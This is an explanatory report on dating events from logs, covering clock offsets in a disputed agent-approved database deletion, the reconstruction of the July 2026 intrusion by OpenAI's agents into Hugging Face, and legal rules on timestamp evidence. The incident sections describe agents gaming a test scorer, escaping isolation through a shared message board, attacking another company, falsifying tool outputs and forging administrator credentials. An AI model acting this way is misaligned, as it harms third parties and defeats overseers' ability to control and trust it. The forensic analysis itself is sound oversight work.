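| 13:48:30.4 | 13:48:28.2 | 2.2 seconds |
| 13:55:12.7 | 13:55:10.3 | 2.4 seconds |
| 14:00:46.1 | 14:00:43.8 | 2.3 seconds |

It would be natural to take the average, 2.3 seconds, but that would be a mistake. Each request took some time to arrive, and the database server's clock kept running in the meantime. The difference between the two readings is therefore the harness clock's lead minus the travel time:

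lead = (time sent − time arrived) + travel time

Travel time can't be negative, so the harness clock was ahead of the database server's by at least the largest difference in the table, 2.4 seconds. That difference came from the request with the shortest travel time, so it is the closest to the actual lead.

An upper limit requires a message sent to the harness. The approval service logged the click at 14:02:07.6, and the harness logged its arrival at 14:02:10.2. This 2.6-second difference includes the travel time, so the harness clock was at most 2.6 seconds ahead of the approval service's. If the approval service's clock and the database server's were each within 0.05 seconds of true time, they differed by at most 0.1 seconds, so the harness clock was at most 2.7 seconds ahead of the database server's.

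The investigator keeps only the range consistent with all the measurements, here 2.4 to 2.7 seconds. The NTP exchange at 14:05 put the lead between 2.38 and 2.42 seconds, which overlaps this range. If the ranges from two measurements did not overlap, one measurement would be wrong or the offset would have changed between them.

### Testing a theory about a clock

Willassen (2008), in *Hypothesis-Based Investigation of Digital Timestamps*, gives a way to test such an estimate without outside time sources. The investigator states a theory of how the clock behaved, called a clock hypothesis:

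c(t) = b(t) + d(t)

Here c(t) is what the clock showed at time t, b(t) is what an ideal clock would have shown, and d(t) is the clock's error according to the theory. The investigator subtracts d(t) from every timestamp and looks for contradictions.

Willassen's first test looks for an effect that still has an earlier time than its cause. In one example, an event dated 9 February 2003 must have come before another dated 12 December 2002. The theory that the clock was always right therefore fails. Willassen applied the test to timestamps from a single clock, but it also works across two clocks if the investigator corrects both to a common standard. With the database server's clock as the standard, the delete command gives these results:

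| Assumed lead of harness clock | Corrected time of "delete sent" | Deletion at 14:02:08.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 14:02:10.9 | contradiction |
| 2.2 seconds | 14:02:08.7 | contradiction |
| 2.4 seconds | 14:02:08.5 | no contradiction |
| 60 seconds | 14:01:10.9 | no contradiction |

A lead of 60 seconds passes the test, but that doesn't prove it is correct, because the test can only rule theories out. The approval service's log rules this one out, since a 60-second lead would mean the harness received the approval almost a minute before anyone clicked.

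The second test looks for log entries stamped with times that the clock could not have shown if the theory were true. Suppose the customer thinks someone set the harness clock forward from 14:01:30.0 to 14:01:32.4. The clock would have skipped the times in between, so an entry stamped 14:01:31.1 would refute the theory, unless the clock showed that time on another occasion.

Proving a clock hypothesis would require having observed the clock throughout its history. Willassen argues that a hypothesis still gains support when it survives tests against many timestamps with many causal links between them. An agent's log should suit such tests because every tool output depends on an earlier tool call.

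### Signs of a changed clock or an altered log

The estimate of 2.4 to 2.7 seconds assumes that the offset stayed the same between the measurements and the incident. Before relying on it, the investigator looks for signs that someone moved the clock or changed a log. The main ones all have innocent explanations as well:

| Sign | What it may mean | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Times run backwards while entry numbers rise | someone set the clock back | an NTP correction, the autumn clock change, or several programs writing to one log |
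| An effect has an earlier time than its cause | someone changed a clock or invented an entry | a steady offset between two machines, or an entry written late |
| Every log on one machine jumps at the same moment | someone reset the clock | an NTP correction, a restart, or a paused virtual machine starting again |
| Entry numbers are missing | someone deleted entries | a crash, a software bug, an overloaded machine, or routine removal of old entries |

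Dreier and colleagues illustrate the first sign with a teaching case. A suspect said she had been watching YouTube at the time of an attempted killing, and her browser history seemed to confirm it. But entry 338 had the time 19:49:05, while entry 373, which came later in the numbering, had an earlier time, 19:47:26.

The method keeps the order of the numbers separate from the order of the times, then links each number to the time in the same entry. If following the links leads from an entry back to itself, the evidence is contradictory, because no entry can come before itself. An investigator can't tell from the loop alone whether the numbers or the times are wrong. An investigator can also use the numbers to place entries without timestamps between entries that have them.

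In a Norwegian court case, the numbers in a phone's database kept rising while the time went back 24 hours, at a moment that mattered to the investigation. Sandvik, who describes the case in *The Reliability Of Clocks As Digital Evidence Under Low Voltage Conditions*, noted that 24 hours is not a round number for a computer, which counts it as 86,400 seconds. The case led to research on whether low voltage can disrupt a phone's clock.

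Other logs on the same machine can help explain a jump. If they all jump together, the machine's clock probably changed, but if only one does, the investigator should suspect that log or the program that wrote it. A jump of exactly one hour in a log that uses local time suggests a time zone or daylight saving change. A jump that brings the clock into line with outside sources looks like a correction, while one that takes it out of line needs another explanation.

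The operating system may also have recorded the change. When Vanini and colleagues set the clock back for another experiment, Windows logged both the old time, 17:01:26, and the new one, 13:07:31. The timestamps in the browser's history also went backwards, from 16:55:34 in entry 117 to 13:21:29 in entry 118.

Such a record shows that the clock changed, but not why. Breitinger and colleagues conclude that deliberate tampering is still hard to tell from a wrong setting. In another *SoK*, on detecting intrusions from computers' activity records, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) warn that a forged series of times can be consistent throughout, so the absence of warning signs doesn't rule out tampering.

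### The merged timeline

If the investigator finds no sign that the harness clock moved, they next convert every entry to the database server's clock. The two harness entries move back by 2.4 to 2.7 seconds, so each becomes an interval. The click also becomes an interval, because the approval service's clock could differ from the database server's by 0.1 seconds.

| Entry | Written by | Earliest time | Latest time |
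|---|---|---|---|
| Click on "approve" | approval service | 14:02:07.5 | 14:02:07.7 |
| Approval received | harness | 14:02:07.5 | 14:02:07.8 |
| Backup started | database server | 14:02:07.6 | 14:02:07.6 |
| Delete sent | harness | 14:02:08.2 | 14:02:08.5 |
| Database deleted | database server | 14:02:08.6 | 14:02:08.6 |

The approval reached the harness by 14:02:07.8, at least 0.8 seconds before the deletion. The logs record times only to a tenth of a second, so rounding could reduce the gap to 0.6 seconds but not reverse the order. On this evidence, the operator is right that the approval came first.

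The investigator then adds happened-before links, one from the click to the harness's receipt of the approval and one from the delete command to the deletion. The first link establishes an order that can't be determined from the overlapping intervals.

The backup has no such link to the approval. Its start time falls within the intervals for both the click and the harness's receipt of the approval, so the investigator should record its order relative to each as unknown. A tool that sorts by a single time per entry would still place the backup before or after each of them, and a reader might mistake that position for a finding. The database server timed both the backup and the deletion with the same clock, so the investigator can tell that the backup started first.

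An investigator should also check any order of events that comes from security software. Heinzl and Nissl found no stated limit on clock error in current intrusion detectors that trace how programs and files affect one another. Of 38 papers on such detectors, 28 assumed the recorded evidence was trustworthy or excluded tampering from their scope. None of the 38 identified which conclusions would still hold if someone had deleted, delayed or forged records.

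### If the agent could set the clock

The result from the harness log depends on three assumptions. The harness must have timestamped each earlier request no later than the request left, because a late timestamp would exaggerate the clock's lead. The log entries must be genuine. The offset must have stayed steady from 13:55, when the request with the 2.4-second difference left, until 14:02. Ordinary drift of 15 parts per million would change the offset by about 6 milliseconds in those seven minutes, which is too little to matter.

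If an agent could set the harness clock between requests, investigators could not assume a steady offset. Suppose the clock was 2.4 seconds ahead at 13:55, correct at 14:02, and 2.4 seconds ahead again by 14:05. The request at 13:55 and the NTP exchange at 14:05 would give the same results as before. But an approval entry stamped 14:02:10.2 would have the correct time, which is 1.6 seconds after the deletion.

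The "delete sent" entry would not rule this out. It requires a lead of more than 2.3 seconds only if it is genuine and on time, which the customer could dispute.

Vanini and colleagues illustrate the same problem with the example of a file apparently opened at 10:02. Time anchors shortly before and after might suggest that the clock was right, but it could have been five hours slow in between, in which case the file was opened at 15:02. In an experiment with an accurate clock, the nearest anchors were 96 minutes before a file was created and 71 minutes after. The researchers rated these as weak evidence that the clock was right when the file was created, then raised the rating one step after finding no other sign of a clock change.

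In the dispute, the investigator would look for a backward step of 2.4 seconds between 13:55 and 14:02, and a forward step before 14:05. The operating system's log might record both steps, unless an agent with administrator rights had altered it.

The approval service and the database server don't use the harness's clock. Their logs show the click no later than 14:02:07.7 and the deletion at 14:02:08.6. Allowing for rounding, the person clicked at least 0.8 seconds before the deletion, even if the harness clock was wrong.

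Without a reliable harness clock, the investigator can no longer tell whether the agent waited for the approval. The agent might have sent the command just before the click, if the database server then took more than a second to carry it out. To rule that out, the investigator would need the database server's record of when the command arrived.

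## How the July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was dated

The database dispute depends on a few log entries. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they left well over a thousand transcripts, none of which gave times for individual actions. Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a team from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research each reconstructed the events. Their accounts are a practical test of how well investigators can date a large incident.

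### The incident

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into software through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but the agents found they could leave each other messages on Artifactory, a shared server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. On 10 July they found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet, on 11 July they ran commands on the company's servers, and on 13 July they lost access. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.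 OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

### Three accounts and their records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The company published a fuller timeline on 27 July. According to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, this timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The earliest action came two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, so part of the record must describe activity elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed.

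On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a table of key events and their times, to the minute, in UTC. A few entries indicate their source, such as a request logged by the system that relays web traffic. No entry has a margin of error. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate the main findings.

Wijk and colleagues published their investigation the same day. They had spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they received about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. This was too much to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied.

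These accounts are less independent than the security blog breached.company suggests. It calls them independent, along with a fourth from JFrog, the developer of Artifactory, and says that they corroborate each other. But Wijk and colleagues worked on data that OpenAI supplied, and they took some technical details of the attack from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines. OpenAI says that their assessment informed its own analysis. The two companies had also been comparing evidence since 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

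If OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues give the same time for an event, it may only be because both read OpenAI's records in the same way. They wrote separately, though, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Hugging Face's own logs are the closest to an outside record, but they also need some caution because the agents gained administrator rights on parts of the company's systems, and the company had to separate real damage from decoy activity.

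### Estimating a time for every action

The transcripts came with approximate start and end times. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the times of all the single actions with the time and computing power available, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them:

1. They searched for reference times, moments when a tool call had shown the agent the real time. For example, the agent might have run a command that prints the date, or received a web reply with a fresh date in its header.
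2. A program extracted these times. It checked that each one came from the right tool call and its result, and ignored other text that merely looked like a date. It discarded times that conflicted with the transcript's start and end or with the order of its entries.
3. For the early part of some transcripts, they also used the time of the agent's first post on the message board, if they could match the post to the command that created it.
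4. Between two reference times, they spread the entries evenly.
5. Before the first reference time and after the last, they continued the pace of nearby entries if at least four reference times fitted a straight line well. Otherwise they used the transcript's approximate start or end time.
6. They adjusted the estimates for container resets, which returned an agent's working environment to an earlier state. OpenAI withheld the details of this adjustment as intellectual property.

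Step 4 is linear interpolation. If t₁ and t₂ are two reference times with n steps between them, the estimated time of step k is

t = t₁ + (k ÷ n) × (t₂ − t₁).

With reference times of 10:00:00 and 10:10:00 and 20 steps between them, the estimate for step 5 is 10:02:30. The formula assumes that every step takes 30 seconds. If step 3 was a slow command that took eight minutes, and the other 19 steps split the remaining two minutes equally, step 5 finished at about 10:08:25, almost six minutes later than estimated.

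Step 5 happened between 10:00 and 10:10, regardless of how long each step took, if both reference times are right and the transcript is in order. This ten-minute range is the action's uncertainty interval, and it is safer evidence than the single estimate when the action is disputed.

### What the accuracy test covered

Wijk and colleagues tested the method in about 139,000 cases by hiding one reference time, estimating it from the others, and comparing the estimate with the hidden value.

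| Measure | Error |
|---|---|
| Median | about 12 seconds |
| 90th percentile | about 1 minute |
| Share of estimates within 5 minutes | 99.8% |
| Fifth-largest error | about 20 minutes |
| Largest error | about 9 hours |

The remaining 0.2 percent is still roughly 280 cases with errors of more than five minutes.

These figures make the method look more accurate than it is, because reference times tend to cluster. For example, an agent might make 50 web requests in ten minutes, each showing the time, and then work on local files for three hours without seeing a clock. Hiding one of the 50 times is an easy test, since the neighbouring times are only seconds away. The three hours can't be tested this way, because they contain no known time to hide. The method would score almost perfectly on this agent's record even if its estimates for those three hours were off by an hour.

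The test also left out the beginnings and ends of transcripts, because it required another reference time on each side. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn that estimates in these stretches may be off by hours. They built the method quickly with the help of AI agents and found some faults in its software.

A second check compared the method's times for 20 actions with exact times from OpenAI. The ten reference times were right to within a few seconds, and the ten estimates were right to within a few minutes. The sample is small, but the check uses a separate record, whereas the larger test only compares times in tool outputs with each other. The second check also shows that OpenAI could recover exact times for at least some actions. A few hundred more exact times, from stretches with few reference times, would have revealed much more about the method's weak points.

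### Which questions of order the estimates can settle

An investigator doesn't need the estimated times to order events within one transcript, because the entries are already in sequence. The estimates are useful for ordering events from different agents. If each estimate is within five minutes of the true time, two estimates must differ by more than ten minutes to establish which event came first.

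The main stages of the attack easily meet that standard. An agent posted Hugging Face credentials to the message board on the morning of 10 July, and agents first read a file from a Hugging Face server about 19 hours later. They first ran a command there more than 11 hours after that. Even an error of several hours would not reverse this order.

When events are minutes apart, the messages are better evidence of their order than the timestamps. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that created an inbox on the board so that others could leave replies in one place. About seven minutes later, a second agent looked at the inbox and made one like it. Because the second agent had seen the first inbox, that inbox came earlier under Lamport's happened-before relation, regardless of the timestamps.

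However, an earlier event did not necessarily influence a later one. On the evening of 9 July, one agent made a mailbox that nobody used. About five hours later, another agent made an inbox, and Wijk and colleagues believe it had the idea independently. In its reasoning, the second agent described the inbox as a new convention and mentioned no earlier one.

The estimates were less certain for the history of falsified tool calls. At least three agents seem to have falsified calls shortly before the agent whose technique spread to the others. One of the three stopped running about 22 seconds after its success, probably because its experiment had crashed its own system. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the other two agents' techniques did not spread, and they list inaccurate timestamps as one possibility. The estimates placed another apparent case before the message board existed. Wijk and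 colleagues suspect that the transcript was out of order, that the estimate was far off, or that the case was not tampering.

This method is far too coarse to measure a gap of 0.8 seconds, like the one between the click and the deletion in the database dispute. That would require clock readings from the systems that carried out the actions.

### Damage to the transcripts

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain tool calls that agents falsified. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. Their search missed some cases they knew about from other evidence, so they expect the true number to be higher. They acknowledge that a sufficiently skilled falsification might leave no trace in a transcript, though they would then expect to have seen some cases of intermediate skill.

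OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This seems to conflict with the altered outputs in the transcripts it gave to Wijk and colleagues. The two could be consistent if the transcripts came from a different log, or if OpenAI was describing different attempts. If OpenAI has an unaltered log, it would be a better source for a timeline than the transcripts.

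A container reset erased the recent part of an agent's transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board. One agent noticed messages that it had written but did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after joining the board.

To help the agents time these resets, one of them built a system that posted regular updates to the board. When the updates stopped, the last one gave the approximate time of the reset, just as a break in a regular series of timestamp tokens dates a failure.

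Some transcripts also end too early. In one case, an agent started a background program that posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript stopped. Using the end of the transcript to date the end of the agent's activity could have given a time that was hours too early.

### The late copy of the message board

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. According to OpenAI's table, agents had forged administrator credentials for Artifactory by 08:46 on 13 July, and other agents regained administrator access on 19 July. An administrator of such a server can normally delete entries, so the board was open to changes for days before anyone copied it.

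Wijk and colleagues think significant changes are unlikely. They found agents trying to edit or delete messages, but no sign that any had succeeded, and the agents had little reason to do so. But their transcripts stop at 13 July, so they could not check what agents did with their new rights over the following week. A timestamped digest of the server's storage from before 13 July would have let them test whether the older entries had changed.

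The copy is also missing some messages, because agents also communicated through other parts of Artifactory and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the copied section held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues did not examine this figure closely, but their evidence is consistent with it.

### Reference times read from tool output

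The falsified tool calls are a problem for the dating method because most of the reference times come from tool output. An agent that can falsify one command's output could also falsify the output of one that prints the date. Every estimate between that false time and the next reference time would then be wrong.

The extraction program gives some protection against false times by rejecting any that contradict the order of the transcript. A single false time is therefore accepted only if it falls between its neighbours. The error is negligible if the neighbours are 20 seconds apart, but it could be large if they are three hours apart. A series of times all shifted by the same few minutes might also be accepted, as long as it still fitted the approximate start and end times. Hiding one of the shifted times and predicting it from the others would not expose the error, because the prediction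 would be wrong by the same amount.

OpenAI's exact times could expose a false reference time, but only ten of them tested reference times. If a quarter of all reference times had been wrong, ten chosen at random would still all have been right about 6 percent of the time. The test is even weaker if false times occur mainly in the transcripts with falsified calls, which are about 7 percent of the total. If each of the ten was equally likely to come from any transcript, there was a 46 percent chance that none came from a transcript with a known falsified call.

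Wijk and colleagues report no agent that falsified the time to mislead an investigator. The agents they studied were trying to convince the scorer that they had solved their tasks properly, and a false time would not have helped much with that. But agents can change a recorded time for other reasons. OpenAI describes a training task that required a social media post to show a particular update time. The agent's tools had no setting for this, so it went outside them to change the time.

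The message board could have supplied safer reference times. A post appears both in the agent's transcript and on the Artifactory server, which timestamped it independently. Until agents gained administrator rights on the server, an agent that falsified its own tool output could not easily have changed the server's timestamp too. Wijk and colleagues used only an agent's first post as a time reference, and only to improve coverage of the early parts of transcripts. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files, so investigators could have checked the times in tool output against many more posts.

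Some agents also put times in their messages. The server dated one note about a new mailbox to 21:13 UTC, and the note contains the text "OS2113", apparently the agent's own clock reading. An investigator could compare such readings with the server's times to look for clocks that had shifted. The comparison would be precise only to the minute and would rely on times the agent itself reported.

### Matching messages to actions

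Wijk and colleagues also used the board as a second record to test whether their transcripts were complete enough. They took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

The first attempt showed that a large part of the evidence was missing. The team then had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of the 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three to their senders. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15. It then tried about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 percent. A timeline based on the team's initial transcripts would have left out most of the attackers.

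OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, chosen by a simple search for text connected with the board. The investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages from 7 to 13 July:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Matched to the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Matched to an agent, but not to an action | 6 |
| Not matched to any agent | 1 |

When Wijk and colleagues could match a message to an agent but not to an exact action, it was usually because the transcript had ended early or lost activity in a reset. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90 percent of it. Because they sampled 100 messages, the share of all messages that they could match to an exact action might be anywhere from about 86 to 97 percent.

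The larger collection changed the findings as well as the numbers. The investigators discovered the falsified tool calls only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them.

The test could miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board. The test starts from messages on the board, and OpenAI chose the new transcripts because they mentioned the board.

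### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI had considerable influence over the investigation. It set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and requested one of the seven questions the investigators agreed to answer. It supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's response.

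Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again. They say these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their claims and conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

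OpenAI's conduct supports them to some extent. It invited the team back twice and provided the larger set of transcripts after the first message test showed how much was missing. If OpenAI had wanted to hide the scale of the attack, it could have stopped cooperating after the first visit.

The end date is the most damaging restriction for the timeline. The outside team saw no transcripts from 13 to 20 July, when agents had the most power to alter the message board. Of the three reports, only OpenAI's describes what agents did inside the company's systems that week. The withheld adjustment for resets is a smaller problem, but it prevents anyone else from fully reproducing the estimated times.

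### How long the intrusion lasted

Hugging Face's first disclosure said that the intruder had moved into several internal clusters "over a weekend". Many news reports took this to mean that the whole attack had lasted a weekend, and breached.company later corrected its coverage. The company's timeline of 27 July, in a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, put the intruder's time inside its infrastructure at "roughly two and a half days". The whole sequence of recovered actions lasted about four and a half days.

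The different figures mostly reflect different starting points. With Hugging Face's last recovered action, at 14:14 on 13 July, as the end, the durations are:

| Starting point | Time (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| First action that Hugging Face recovered | 9 July, 02:28 | 4 days 12 hours |
| First file read from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 04:38 | 2 days 10 hours |
| First command run on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 1 day 22 hours |

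The last two starting times come from OpenAI's table. Hugging Face's figure of two and a half days fits best when counted from the first file read. The original phrase was also partly right, since the agents spread through the clusters on 11 and 12 July, a Saturday and a Sunday.

Another of Hugging Face's figures seems to count from a different starting point. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents took 4 hours and 53 minutes to go from their first foothold to root access (full control) on a cluster's machines. Counting from the first command puts root access at 21:00 on 11 July, which fits OpenAI's account of that evening. Counting from the first file read would put it at 09:31, more than six hours before the first command in OpenAI's account. An investigator who combined the two durations without checking their starting points would get an impossible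 sequence.

### The same events in all three accounts

Three events appear in all the accounts. In the first, the agents set up a base outside OpenAI for the attack by taking over a customer's sandbox, an isolated computing environment, at the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face's dates for the first two events come from noze's summary of its timeline, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

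| Event | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents set up a base outside OpenAI | 9 July (sandbox escape and command and control) | 9 July, 08:30 (first code run in the Modal sandbox) and 11:34 (first confirmed root access there) | morning of 9 July |
| Agents get into Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 11 July, 04:38 (first file read) and 16:07 (first command) | 11 July, about 04:40 and about 16:00 |
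| Attack on Hugging Face ends | 13 July (last recovered action at 14:14) | 13 July | 13 July |

All three accounts agree on the day of each event, and OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues agree to within minutes on the entry into the servers. OpenAI's table lists an agent sharing the exposed credentials at 09:41 on 10 July, and Wijk and colleagues place this shortly after about 09:40. However, OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked.

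The daily totals offer a comparison that depends less on OpenAI's records. For each day, noze gives the number of actions that Hugging Face recovered:

| Day | Actions recovered by Hugging Face | Activity described by Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | agents gain use of the Modal sandbox |
| 10 July | 1,135 | agents find credentials and ask for access to datasets |
| 11 July | 7,677 | hundreds of agents join the attack, and message traffic peaks |
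| 12 July | 3,892 | many agents stop at about 01:30 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

Both sets of records peak on 11 July and show less activity on the 12th. Neither the falsified tool calls nor the late copy of the board is likely to have produced the same pattern in Hugging Face's count.

OpenAI dates the first write to the rebuilt server's message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the start of the main board to about 23:00, a difference much larger than any likely clock error. Wijk and colleagues also report that the agent that started the board had discovered how to create entries seven hours before it posted its first message. So OpenAI probably dated the first test entry, while Wijk and colleagues dated the first entry meant for other agents to read.

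The accounts also begin at different times. OpenAI's has agents reaching an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July, more than a day before the earliest action Hugging Face recovered, at 02:28 on 9 July. The dates don't conflict, because each timeline can only start with the earliest event in the surviving records, and missing records can only make the start look later than it was.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's time of 08:30 for the first code run in the Modal sandbox. OpenAI's table shows that an agent had posted full instructions for breaking into the sandbox almost five hours earlier, at 03:32, so agents may have run code there before the first run that OpenAI found.

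## What courts and regulators accept as proof of time

OpenAI and Hugging Face could publish their timelines of the July 2026 incident without meeting any rule of evidence, but the parties to the database dispute would have to convince a court. Courts separate admissibility, which is whether they may consider a piece of evidence, from weight, which is how much they believe it. A log with an unreliable clock is usually admissible, so most arguments about time are about weight. Some laws also create presumptions, which require a court to accept a fact unless the other side produces evidence against it. A presumption may decide the case if neither side can prove how a clock behaved that afternoon.

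### Qualified timestamps in the European Union

The eIDAS Regulation, the EU's law on electronic signatures and related services, has two rules on timestamps, which are reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 41 Legal effect of electronic time stamps*. A court may not reject a timestamp merely because it is electronic or not "qualified". If the timestamp is qualified, the court must presume that its date and time are accurate and that the data is intact. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes that this presumption applies throughout the EU. The UK's version of the regulation, in *Chapter III Trust Services*, has the same two rules.

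Under the first rule, the operator could submit an ordinary token from a timestamping authority, and probably a Roughtime chain or a Bitcoin proof. The operator would have to persuade the court that the evidence was reliable, most likely with an expert's help. With a qualified timestamp, the customer would instead have to show that it was unreliable.

Under Article 42, a qualified timestamp must bind the time to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes, and its time source must be accurate and linked to UTC. A qualified provider must also sign or seal it, or use an equivalent method. A provider becomes qualified when a national supervisory body approves it and adds it to a public trusted list.

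*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* names two technical standards and adds its own requirements. A timestamp provider must generate and keep its signing key in certified hardware, and use only algorithms from a list that ENISA publishes. It must also scan its network for vulnerabilities every quarter and commission a penetration test every year. Supervisors presume that a provider complies with eIDAS if it meets the standards and these requirements, but it may demonstrate compliance in other ways.

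Under these standards, a qualified token contains a field declaring that it is qualified. This is only the provider's own declaration, but an investigator can check the trusted list to see whether the provider was qualified on the date of the token.

Article 41 doesn't explain how to rebut the presumption, so national courts apply their own rules of evidence. *eIDAS Qualified Timestamps*, a page by the timestamping company Anchorify, describes the presumption as shifting the burden of proof to the challenger. The customer would therefore need more than the general point that clocks can be wrong, such as evidence that the authority's clock was faulty that day, that someone had stolen the authority's key, or that the token covers a number nobody published until after the token's date.

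If the token for entry 4812, dated 14:02:08.3, had been qualified, the court would presume that the entry existed at that time, in exactly that form. It would not presume that a person had approved anything, that the harness had recorded every refusal, or that the entry referred to this deletion.

The parties could also dispute the time. The database server recorded the deletion at 14:02:08.6, three tenths of a second after the time on the token. The operator would argue that the court must presume the token's time is accurate, so the approval entry came first. The customer would point to the token's accuracy field, which allows an error of half a second. Article 41 presumes "the accuracy of the date and the time", but doesn't say how precise that is. The customer has the better argument, because the authority stated the margin.

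A 2024 amendment to eIDAS introduced the qualified electronic ledger, whose records are legally presumed to be in the correct chronological order and unaltered. One or more qualified providers must create and manage the ledger, so an open network such as Bitcoin doesn't meet the definition. The presumption about order covers only the order of the records in the ledger. If the harness had registered the approval and the delete command in the wrong order, the ledger would keep that wrong order.

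### Getting a log into an American court

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 41. A party has to authenticate a log, meaning that it shows the log is what the party claims, and deal with any objection that the contents are hearsay. Four federal rules matter most:

| Rule | What the party has to show | What may still be in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 901 | enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is genuine | whether it is genuine, and whether its contents are right |
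| 902(13) | a qualified person's certificate that the system produces accurate results | whether this output is reliable |
| 902(14) | a qualified person's certificate that a copy matches the original, usually by comparing digests | whether someone changed the original before the copying |
| 803(6), business records | a person with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time, as part of a regular business practice | whether the source or method was trustworthy |

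Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes the authentication standard in Rule 901 as low. Furman is a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a log by describing the system that produced it and showing that the system gives accurate results. That wording confuses authenticity with reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses an October 2025 committee memo on whether to abolish the provision. According to the memo, abolishing it might make simple machine-generated evidence harder to authenticate.

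Certificates under Rules 902(13) and (14) let a party authenticate a log without calling a witness. In the database dispute, an examiner could copy the harness log, compute the digests of the original and the copy, and certify that they match. The digests would also match if the operator had rewritten the log the day before the examiner copied it. A certificate under Rule 902(13) describes the system's accuracy, but as Furman's report notes, the other side can still object that the information is unreliable. A certificate that the harness "produces accurate results" would do little to rebut an NTP measurement showing that its clock was 2.4 seconds fast.

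Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally don't treat an automatic timestamp as hearsay, because no person stated it. If an employee had typed "I checked the backup before approving", that sentence would be hearsay, and the operator would probably rely on the exception for business records. The exception suits a log that the harness writes during every run, but it suits a timeline written for the lawsuit much less well. A court can also refuse to apply the exception if the customer shows that the records were kept in an untrustworthy way.

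### Statements by the AI itself

A transcript can also contain the agent's own account, such as "the user has approved the deletion". No person made that statement, so the hearsay rule probably doesn't exclude it. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin considers this a gap, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). An expert who relies on an AI tool has to show that it is reliable, but no rule directly prevents an ordinary witness from repeating what a chatbot concluded. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, and courts would use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit.

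The federal committee instead proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The committee took public comments from August 2025 to February 2026. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" too broad, and LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that parties, especially in criminal cases, were already presenting AI evidence without experts.

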